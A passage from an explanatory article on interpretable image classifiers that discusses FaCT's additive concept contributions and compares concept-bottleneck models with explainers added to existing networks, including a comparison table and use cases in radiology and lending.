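
(w · x) · |cos(w, x)|^(B−1)

where cos(w, x) measures how closely the two point in the same direction. For any given input, the second factor is just a number, so the result is a weighted sum of the entries of x. A stack of such layers also reduces to a weighted sum. Each class score therefore equals the sum of the concepts' contributions, and each concept's value equals the sum of the pixels' contributions. In one picture of a school bus, a concept for the colour yellow supplies 4.3% of the "school bus" score.

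These sums are exact, but they do not always predict what happens when an input changes. Take B = 2, w = (1, 0) and x = (3, 4). The cosine is 0.6 and the output is 3 · 0.6 = 1.8. The second entry contributes nothing to this output, but setting it to zero raises the cosine to 1 and the output to 3. A user who wants to know what would happen without a concept must still remove it and run the network again.

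*FaCT* reports competitive accuracy on ImageNet and a user study in which people found its concepts more interpretable than those of earlier methods. It also notes that the concepts may not match any parts that people have annotated. For example, one concept responds to ships' masts, which are not in the annotations. *FaCT* uses another vision network, DINOv2, to check that a concept responds to similar things across images. This consistency makes a concept easier to name, but a user may still lack a word for it or use the word differently.

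### Choosing between the two routes

| | Supervised bottleneck | Explainer for an existing network |
|---|---|---|
| When people supply labels | Before or during training | After training |
| Accuracy of the network | Similar on knee x-rays, 2 to 7 points lower on birds | Unchanged |
| Errors in the bird concepts | 3.1% to 3.4% | 9.3% with linear probes |
| Step from concepts to output | Exact, if the user sees everything it uses | Needs separate testing |
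| New user or vocabulary | New labels and further training | New labels and a new map |
| Network already in use | Has to be replaced | Can be explained |

Koh and colleagues' comparison suggests that the same concept labels produce more accurate concepts when they are used to train the network than when they are applied afterwards. It doesn't establish how many labels each method needs to reach the same degree of alignment, and a network can score well on the bird labels by recognising the species. Building the concepts in also still requires labels for unusual combinations of concepts.

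A bottleneck is the better choice when the task already has an agreed vocabulary and people will want to correct the concepts. For example, radiologists grade a knee x-ray using a short list of findings. Koh and colleagues point out that asking a doctor for a few more answers about an x-ray can cost less than obtaining another x-ray. The developer should still label what is visible in each image and test whether each concept prediction depends on the right part of the image.

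If the vocabulary leaves out something the task requires, a bottleneck either loses accuracy or is likely to carry the missing information inside its concepts. A direct path from the image to the output can restore the accuracy, but then the concepts no longer account for the whole prediction. In *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, Sinha and Zhang (2025) compared ten designs on six criteria, including leakage, and found none that met all six.

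An explainer is more practical when several groups need different vocabularies, because each group can have its own map while the network stays the same. The two approaches can also be combined. If a hospital builds clinical concepts into a network, a patient's explainer can start from those concepts instead of from a much longer M. It then needs fewer labels, as long as the clinical concepts capture what the patient means.

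Training a concept bottleneck model does not explain why an existing network made a particular decision. A lender that has to explain last month's refusal cannot use an explanation from a model it trained afterwards, even if that model produces the same decision for the applicant.
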